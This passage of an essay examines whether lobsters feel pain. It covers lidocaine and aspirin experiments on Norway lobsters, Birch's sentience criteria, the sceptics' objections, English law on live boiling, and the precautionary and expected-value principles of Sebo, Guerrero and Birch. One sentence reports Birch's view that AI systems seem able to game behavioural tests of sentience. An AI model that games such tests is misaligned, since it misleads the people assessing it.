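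Elwood counts six studies in which decapods reacted to chemicals that hurt mammals, so the prawn result is not isolated. The results may conflict because the species differ, as Puri and Faulkes suggested. If so, it would be harder to apply the prawn result to lobsters, because crayfish, the closest relatives of lobsters in either experiment, did not react.

### Norway lobsters on painkillers

Researchers finally tested lobsters themselves in 2026. For *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus in Norway lobsters*, Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues bought 105 male Norway lobsters from a supplier near Gothenburg and divided them into seven groups of 15. Three groups received a ten-second electric shock in seawater. One of these had first spent an hour in water containing lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and another had been injected with aspirin. The other four groups served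 as comparisons and were handled, given drugs or left alone, but not shocked.

Every lobster shocked without a drug flipped its tail to escape, typically about ten times in the ten seconds. Of the 13 lobsters in each group whose behaviour the researchers could analyse, only 7 flipped their tails after lidocaine and 3 after aspirin. Lobsters that were not shocked never flipped their tails. The drugs did not make the lobsters less active in their home tanks, so the drugs had not simply sedated them.

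This is good evidence that Norway lobsters detect harmful shocks and that common painkillers interfere with the response. It is weaker evidence of pain, because lidocaine blocks nerves and, as Jones's critic pointed out, could quieten an animal that was never in pain. The tail flick is also the response that Elwood's group classed as a reflex in prawns. Afterwards, shocked lobsters were no more active than lobsters that the researchers had only carried to the shock tank and back, so the experiment showed no sign of lasting distress from the shock itself.

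The aspirin result is harder to interpret. The injected lobsters groomed more even before the shock, and they had more lactate in their blood two hours later. Kasiouras and colleagues had no group that received an injection without aspirin, so they can't tell whether the aspirin, the ethanol they dissolved it in or the needle was responsible. They say they ran out of time to test such a group.

The shock was also much weaker than a stun. Its field strength was about 9 volts per metre, while researchers who stunned edible crabs used 530 volts per metre for the first second. Electrical stunning is humane only if the shock is strong enough, and a weak stunner might give a lobster the kind of shock that these animals tried to escape.

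### The 2021 review and the sceptics

The British government commissioned a review of this evidence from a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Birch and his colleagues (2021) set out eight criteria, which run roughly as follows:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
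4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against getting something else it wants.
6. It protects an injured part of its body, for instance by rubbing or guarding it.
7. It learns to avoid harm, beyond merely getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values a painkiller when it is injured.

They then judged how confident they could be that each group of animals met each criterion. True crabs met five with high or very high confidence, which counted as strong evidence of sentience. Lobsters and crayfish met three, which counted as substantial evidence. These grades measure the evidence rather than the animals' feelings, and lobsters may have the lower grade partly because researchers have spent more time on crabs, which are smaller and easier to keep in numbers. According to Elwood, nobody has yet tested the last criterion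 in any crustacean. Testing it would be tricky because a crab that lingers where it received morphine may just be having trouble walking.

Elwood objects that the list leaves out lasting changes that don't involve learning, such as the hermit crabs' haste to change shells, which he considers some of the best evidence. Others doubt that all eight criteria deserve equal weight. Nociceptors, for example, are necessary for the usual kinds of pain but do little to show that an animal feels pain, as *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024) also points out.

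Diggles and colleagues (2024) reject the whole approach in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*. They accuse influential reviews of cherry-picking, say that Barr's prawn result did not replicate, and object that researchers are too quick to call behaviour consistent with pain. They want scientists to avoid the word "pain" until someone has unequivocally proved sentience, and they compare research on the subject to belief in the tooth fairy. Sceptics had argued in earlier papers that crustaceans respond purely by reflex and that their brains lack the necessary structures.

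Elwood replies that Diggles and colleagues leave out studies in which crabs did react to acid and formalin, which is also cherry-picking. The argument from missing brain structures is the same one as in the festival quiz, and it fails for the same reason. The demand for proof fails too, because no animal could meet it. Elwood also notes that many of the sceptics have links to the fishing industry. Those links are relevant but don't make the sceptics wrong, and Elwood has an interest too, because he is defending his life's work.

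The sceptics' objection that the evidence is narrow is stronger. In 2019 Diggles called it a few dubious studies on a small number of animals and species. Elwood answered that his laboratory's thirteen experiments averaged about 92 animals each. That answers the complaint about the number of animals, but the experiments covered only four species, in an order that has thousands. The crayfish and Norway lobster studies help because they come from other laboratories and concern animals more closely related to the lobster Wallace wrote about. On the whole, research since 2004 has made Wallace's suspicion more reasonable, though more so for crabs than for lobsters.

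### What British law requires

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises decapods as sentient and set up an Animal Sentience Committee to advise on policy, but it sets no rules for cooking lobsters. Decapods also remain outside the main Animal Welfare Act, as Crustacean Compassion complains in *Join the #PodSquad*.

The rule that may matter in kitchens is older than the Act. England's 2015 regulations on the killing of animals prohibit causing an animal "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering" while killing it. The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, argues that live boiling is already illegal because it causes a sentient animal suffering that quicker methods would avoid. It threatened to sue the government over this, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). The argument depends on lobsters being able to suffer, and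 the Act supplies that premise by declaring them sentient.

The government has largely accepted this reading. In the *Animal welfare strategy for England*, published on 22 December 2025, the environment department, Defra, promised guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method", but gave no date. When an MP asked for one in March 2026, the minister Angela Eagle replied that the guidance was "under development" (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). The guidance does not seem to have appeared by early December.

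The government's animal welfare strategy applies to England and sets 2030 as the target for its improvements as a whole. It does not support Species Unite's claim to its supporters that live boiling will be illegal in the United Kingdom from that year. It is also unclear whether a new law is coming. The trade site The Staff Canteen, in *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, tells chefs that the strategy contains neither a ban nor a timetable, and that a prohibition would need further legislation. The Animal Law Foundation thinks live boiling is already prohibited. Until the guidance appears or a court rules, it is unclear how much legal risk a chef in London takes by boiling a live lobster.

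The industry expects the change to affect small businesses most. In *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain says all the major British processors already use electrical stunning, and the main supermarkets stopped selling live crustaceans many years ago. That leaves fishmongers and restaurants as the businesses most affected. The association expects the guidance to allow stunning, double spiking for crabs and full-length splitting for lobsters, and to rule out chilling or freezing a conscious animal. It thinks prawns and shrimps will be exempt. It also worries that officials settled the main aims before consulting anyone.

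### Bans elsewhere, and New York's bill

Switzerland banned boiling live decapods in 2018 and requires cooks to stun them with electricity first. New Zealand, Norway, Austria and parts of Australia also ban boiling lobsters alive, according to Kasiouras and colleagues. Sources disagree about Italy and France. Elwood says Italy has a ban and France protects decapods, but the Shellfish Association of Great Britain finds controls only in parts of Italy and none in France.

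The newest US proposal is a New York City bill to stop restaurants from boiling live crustaceans, which City Council members Oswald Feliz and Harvey Epstein proposed on 19 November 2026. A first violation would bring a warning, and later ones a fine of $100 per lobster, according to *NYC restaurateurs shellshocked as City Council mulls woke ban* (McCarthy and Oliveira 2026) in the *New York Post*. One restaurateur said "This is nuts", and others complained about the nanny state in their kitchens. These objections are to the council's interference and would apply equally to pest-control rules. They don't address whether the lobster suffers. The *Post* also lists England among the places that already ban live boiling, which is premature, because the guidance there has only been promised.

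The New York bill, the Swiss ban and the English guidance all deal with Wallace's question about boiling lobsters alive. None of them aims to stop people from eating lobster or limits the number of lobsters restaurants can kill.

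## How should we treat an animal that may or may not be sentient?

Later experiments have made it more likely that lobsters feel pain, but nobody can be certain, and a cook with a live lobster still has to decide what to do. In a 2015 online post called "Reconsider the Lobster", the philosopher Jeff Sebo drew on Wallace's discussion of how hard it is to establish whether an animal feels pain. He called this the "sentience problem" and complained that philosophers were paying it too little attention. His post assumes that sentient beings deserve moral consideration and that we can't yet be sure, from science or philosophy, which beings are sentient.

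Wallace left the decision to individual conscience, and Sebo asks what a conscientious person should do about the uncertainty. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024) documents Wallace's influence on Sebo's work. In it, Sebo traces his main paper on the problem back to the post, and his 2025 book, *The Moral Circle*, back to that paper.

### Three principles

That paper, Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three rules for dealing with a being that may or may not be sentient:

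- The *incautionary principle* permits people to treat it as non-sentient.
- The *precautionary principle* requires people to treat it as sentient.
- The *expected value principle* requires people to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

Sebo reasonably finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. The incautionary principle spares people from making sacrifices for creatures that may have no interests. But nobody can be certain that other minds exist, so if every doubt counts, the principle permits people to treat dogs, and even one another, as unfeeling. Even if only serious doubts count, it wrongly permits a driver to run over a shape on a foggy road when they can't tell whether it is a coat or a child.

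Under the precautionary principle, the driver should brake. The principle guards against the worse of two mistakes, because a cook who stuns an unfeeling lobster wastes a little effort, while one who boils a feeling lobster may put it through most of a minute of agony. But it ignores how likely each mistake is. If a restaurant catches fire and the owner can save either her dog or a tank of twenty lobsters, the principle requires her to treat all twenty as certainly sentient, although she has much better evidence that the dog is sentient.

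The expected value principle, which Sebo favoured in his 2015 post, takes account of that evidence. If new experiments make it likelier that lobsters are sentient, their interests get more weight. If the chance is one in five, a lobster gets a fifth of the usual weight, even though it either feels pain or doesn't. People insure houses in a similar way, according to the risk of fire. It is harder to say where the probabilities should come from, because nobody has a method for turning evidence such as a hermit crab's change of shell into a percentage.

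In the podcast episode *Sebo on the Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo discusses a utilitarian and a Kantian version of the expected value principle. Utilitarians judge an act by the pleasure and suffering it causes, so they can multiply the lobster's possible suffering by the probability that it suffers and add the result to everyone else's gains and losses.

Kantians ask whether an act treats someone merely as a means, rather than adding up welfare, and Kant himself did not think people could wrong an animal in this way. A Kantian who disagrees with him about animals could multiply the probability that the lobster is sentient by the seriousness of the wrong. A 20 percent chance of sentience would then give the cook a duty a fifth as strong as usual, which a large enough pleasure might outweigh. But Kantians don't usually accept partial duties or let pleasure outweigh a duty. The cook could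 instead have the full duty once the probability passes some threshold, but above that threshold the rule is the same as the precautionary principle.

### One lobster dinner

Let *p* be the probability that a lobster is sentient, *v* the harm of boiling it if it is, and *c* the cost of stunning it first. According to the expected value principle, boiling it unstunned is wrong when

*p* × *v* > *c*

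The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that *p* is 20 percent and *v* is £20, so it would be worth paying £20 to spare a lobster from being boiled alive if it definitely felt pain. Pricing pain is crude, but it puts *v* and *c* in the same units. The Crustastun costs £2,500, which works out at 50p per lobster if a restaurant uses it on 5,000 lobsters and £5 if it uses it on 500.

| Principle | Harm the cook must count | If stunning costs 50p | If stunning costs £5 |
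|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | £0 | May boil unstunned | May boil unstunned |
| Precautionary | £20 | Must stun | Must stun |
| Expected value | £4 | Must stun | May boil unstunned |

The precautionary and expected value principles lead to different conclusions only for the restaurant that sells few lobsters. Even that difference may disappear, because a cook can quickly split a lobster lengthwise with a knife the kitchen already owns. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest method that kills quickly, which is usually low.

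If stunning costs 50p, the answer stays the same even when the other two numbers are far off. With *v* at £20, stunning is worth the money as soon as *p* exceeds 2.5 percent, so even sceptics such as Diggles would have to stun a lobster unless they were at least 97.5 percent sure that it feels nothing. With *p* at 20 percent, stunning is worth the money as long as *v* is above £2.50.

Someone who thinks a lobster's pain hardly matters could set *v* lower still. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes how Singer and Shelly Kagan disagree about this. Singer holds that equal suffering counts equally, so a lobster's pain counts for less only if the lobster suffers less. Kagan thinks the suffering of a being with less sentience or agency also matters less in itself, which would let the cook discount the lobster's pain twice. Birch, the philosopher who led the 2021 review, is closer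 to Singer. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he is inclined to think sentience is enough for an animal to matter, with no "VIP tier" for the intelligent.

The cook can manage with rough guesses, but deciding whether to eat lobster at all is harder because the diner needs to know how much a lobster's life is worth to the lobster. A diner who abstains gives up the extra pleasure of lobster over the next best meal, which is the comparison in Wallace's last footnote. Suppose that this pleasure is worth £10 to the diner. If the cook stuns the lobster, the harm is its death, along with anything it suffered in the trap and the tank. With *p* at 20 percent, eating it is wrong if this harm would be worth more than £50. The harm could be worth close to zero if a painless death is no loss to the lobster, or hundreds of pounds if death is a serious loss to it.

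### Don't know, don't kill

Eight years before Sebo's post, Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, reached a stricter answer about eating animals without any multiplication. In his example, Douglas wants to kill a pig for dinner because he likes the taste, though he has plenty of other food he would enjoy. He has made a reasonable effort to work out whether the pig has significant moral status and still doesn't know, but he kills it anyway. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to matter morally, just as a driver who recklessly runs a red light is to blame even if the junction is empty.

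Guerrero's principle concerns a person who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status. According to the principle, she is blameworthy if she kills it or has it killed, unless she believes that something "of substantial moral significance" compels her to. A diner who picks a lobster from a restaurant tank has it killed, so the principle applies to customers as well as cooks.

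It would also apply to Wallace if he went on eating lobster, since he had thought about the question at length and wrote in a national magazine that he was still confused. But Guerrero does not cite Wallace, and his main example is a pig, so the resemblance is not evidence that the essay influenced him.

Guerrero considers whether pleasure could fall under the exception. He grants that it has some value, and that the enjoyment of eating a particular organism might in principle be important enough, but he doubts that it ordinarily is. For comparison, he thinks having to walk ten miles in the sun is arguably of some moral significance, but not substantial significance. By that standard, the pleasure of a meal would have to matter more than avoiding such a walk to qualify.

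The exception depends on what people believe after a reasonable effort to think it through, so a chef who sincerely believes that a regional cuisine is of great moral importance might escape blame. Guerrero admits that this may look too lenient, but replies that his principle is only about blame, and the chef may still be acting wrongly. He also holds that the more serious an act would be, the more thought it requires beforehand. Wallace's warning about convenient beliefs applies to the chef, who has an obvious motive for finding cuisine so important.

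The word "know" creates another problem. Someone who is 95 percent sure that trees have no moral status still doesn't know it, so under the principle she seems to be blameworthy for using paper. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people who are less than, for example, 80 percent confident. The cook in the worked example, who is exactly 80 percent confident that lobsters feel nothing, would then be excused, which seems wrong. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a building is empty should still look inside before demolishing it, because looking takes little effort and being wrong would be terrible. The expected value principle gets this right because it takes into account the consequences of each choice as well as confidence.

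Guerrero also asks readers to imagine extraterrestrials to whom humans seem as pigs seem to us. We would want them to spare us while they were unsure whether we matter, and he thinks they ought to. But the example puts readers in the place of a being they know matters, so it can't show how much anyone should give up for a being that may not.

Guerrero lists a companion principle, "Don't Know, Don't Injure", which fits Wallace's case of boiling lobsters better. Under it, a person who knows that she doesn't know whether a being can feel pain should not do anything that would hurt it if it could, unless something morally significant compels her to. Guerrero doesn't defend the principle in detail. It would require much less of people who eat lobster, because effective stunning would satisfy it.

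### Proportionate precaution

Jones had also concluded that people should err on the side of caution with lobsters. Birch has given the most detailed account of how cautious they should be.

In a 2017 paper he proposed that lawmakers should not wait for certainty about sentience before taking cost-effective measures against serious harm to animals. He suggested that good experimental evidence of one credible sign of sentience, in one species, should be enough to protect the whole order it belongs to, so that the standard of evidence would be achievable. Lobsters and crabs are both decapods, so under this rule the crab experiments also support protecting lobsters. The rule is generous, but without it researchers would have to test thousands of species one at a time, and people would continue boiling animals in the meantime.

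Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* appeared in 2024. Introducing it on the blog of Oxford University Press (2024), he wrote that "speculation is cheap and settles nothing", since crayfish are sentient according to some speculations and not according to others. The book is about how to make decisions anyway. As Sebo summarises it, a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to call for precautions, which should be in proportion to the risk. Birch would have randomly chosen citizens' assemblies recommend what is proportionate, by asking four questions about each proposal:

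- Is it permissible in principle?
- Is it adequate to bring the risk down to an acceptable level?
- Is it reasonably necessary, or does it do too much?
- Is it consistent with how society handles similar cases?

A rule that restaurants must stun lobsters should do well on all four criteria if the current is strong enough. Slaughterhouses already stun most cattle and pigs. A ban on selling lobster would do more than is needed to prevent pain in the pot. Birch recommends reforms such as stunning for lobsters, though he would ban octopus farming because it is difficult to do humanely. Like the expected value principle, his procedure involves weighing a precaution's drawbacks against the risks, but nobody has to put a number on *p* or *v*.

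Birch suggests that, for consistency, people who accept the farming of mammals and birds under certain welfare standards should perhaps accept the farming of other possibly sentient animals under equivalent ones. If the way people treat cattle is wrong, this reasoning would extend the same wrong to new species. Birch also wants reforms that people with any reasonable view can accept as fair. Sebo reports John Adenitire's related worry that this may give a veto to anyone whose reasonable view favours the status quo.

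Sebo is more radical in his own book, where he argues that any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering deserves some consideration, and that people should eventually end industrial animal farming. The threshold itself is not very demanding. At one in a thousand, the expected harm of boiling the lobster in the worked example would be two pence, so the cook would have to consider the lobster but would not have to stun it.

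Sebo and Birch apply the same reasoning to future AI systems. Birch gives little weight to how these systems behave, because they seem able to game behavioural tests. He looks for evidence of sentience in their design instead.

### Very large numbers of very small animals

Sebo concludes in a 2018 paper that taking uncertain sentience seriously makes morality more demanding than people might have thought, and leaves them more clueless about what to do. For example, farmers kill insects to protect wheat. If insects may be sentient, a diner who gives up lobster for pasta would need to know how many insects died to produce it.

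In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo argues for extending at least some consideration to quintillions of beings. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 percent chance of being sentient and, if sentient, matters a millionth as much as a person. Each then counts for a hundred-millionth of a person, and a quintillion of them count for as much as ten billion people, which is more than are alive. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sebo was asked about the "rebugnant conclusion", the idea that enough tiny animals could matter more than humanity. The name is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the idea that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one.

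In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's and Sebo's books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that the books' reasoning points towards radical change and that Birch and Sebo pull back from it. The criticism has some merit. Birch mostly asks people not to cause gratuitous suffering, and sets aside whether they should also help. Sebo thinks people may put humans first for now, partly because they can't yet support so many other beings. These positions limit what people have to do today, but they don't show that the reasoning is wrong.

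The arithmetic does depend on numbers that nobody has. In the version of the review published in *Ethics* in April 2026, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong begin by saying how little anyone knows about consciousness, including which entities have it and how to test for it. A 1 percent probability that an insect is sentient is little better than a guess, and multiplying it by a quintillion insects also multiplies the error. But even if everyone knew that insects were sentient and mattered very slightly, enough of them would still outweigh humanity. People who can't believe this have to give up the idea that very small amounts of moral weight simply add up.

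The cook can ignore this. Cooking more lobsters means more stunning but also more possible suffering, so the case for stunning each one stays the same, or gets stronger as the cost of the stunning device is spread over more lobsters.

Caution can also do harm if it takes concern away from beings that certainly matter. Danaher makes this argument about artificial beings in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, citing a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues. They asked about 1,000 Americans to place people, animals and parts of nature in circles of moral concern. The total amount of concern seemed to be fixed, and a third of the participants put animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised people. Danaher warns against reading too much into one study with an unrepresentative sample, and says his argument is much less persuasive when a being would receive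 only a low moral status. A rule about stunning gives lobsters very little, and it seems very unlikely to make anyone neglect their neighbours.

### Is sentience the right test?

All of these principles assume that sentience determines moral status, or at least is enough for it. One objection is that sentience is a useless criterion if nobody can tell which animals are sentient. Dung (2022) rejects this objection in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status*, and he seems right to. Juries often find it hard to tell whether a defendant meant to kill, but intention still distinguishes murder from an accident.

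In 2022, the French philosopher François Kammerer argued that if the mind is wholly material, conscious experience probably lacks the special moral importance people give it, and that we should develop an ethics that doesn't rely on sentience. If he is right, we shouldn't base our treatment of animals on the probability of sentience that Sebo and Birch are trying to estimate.

Kammerer's conclusion is hard to accept for anyone in pain. A materialist can say that pain is a process in the nervous system and still bad. But suppose that Kammerer is right, and that what matters is what an animal wants, whether or not the wanting feels like anything. Wallace's interest in preferences would then seem shrewder, and the hermit crabs that gave up good shells to escape shocks would have a moral claim on people without any further proof of pain. But it would be hard to explain why a thermostat that "wants"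 the room to be warmer has no such claim.
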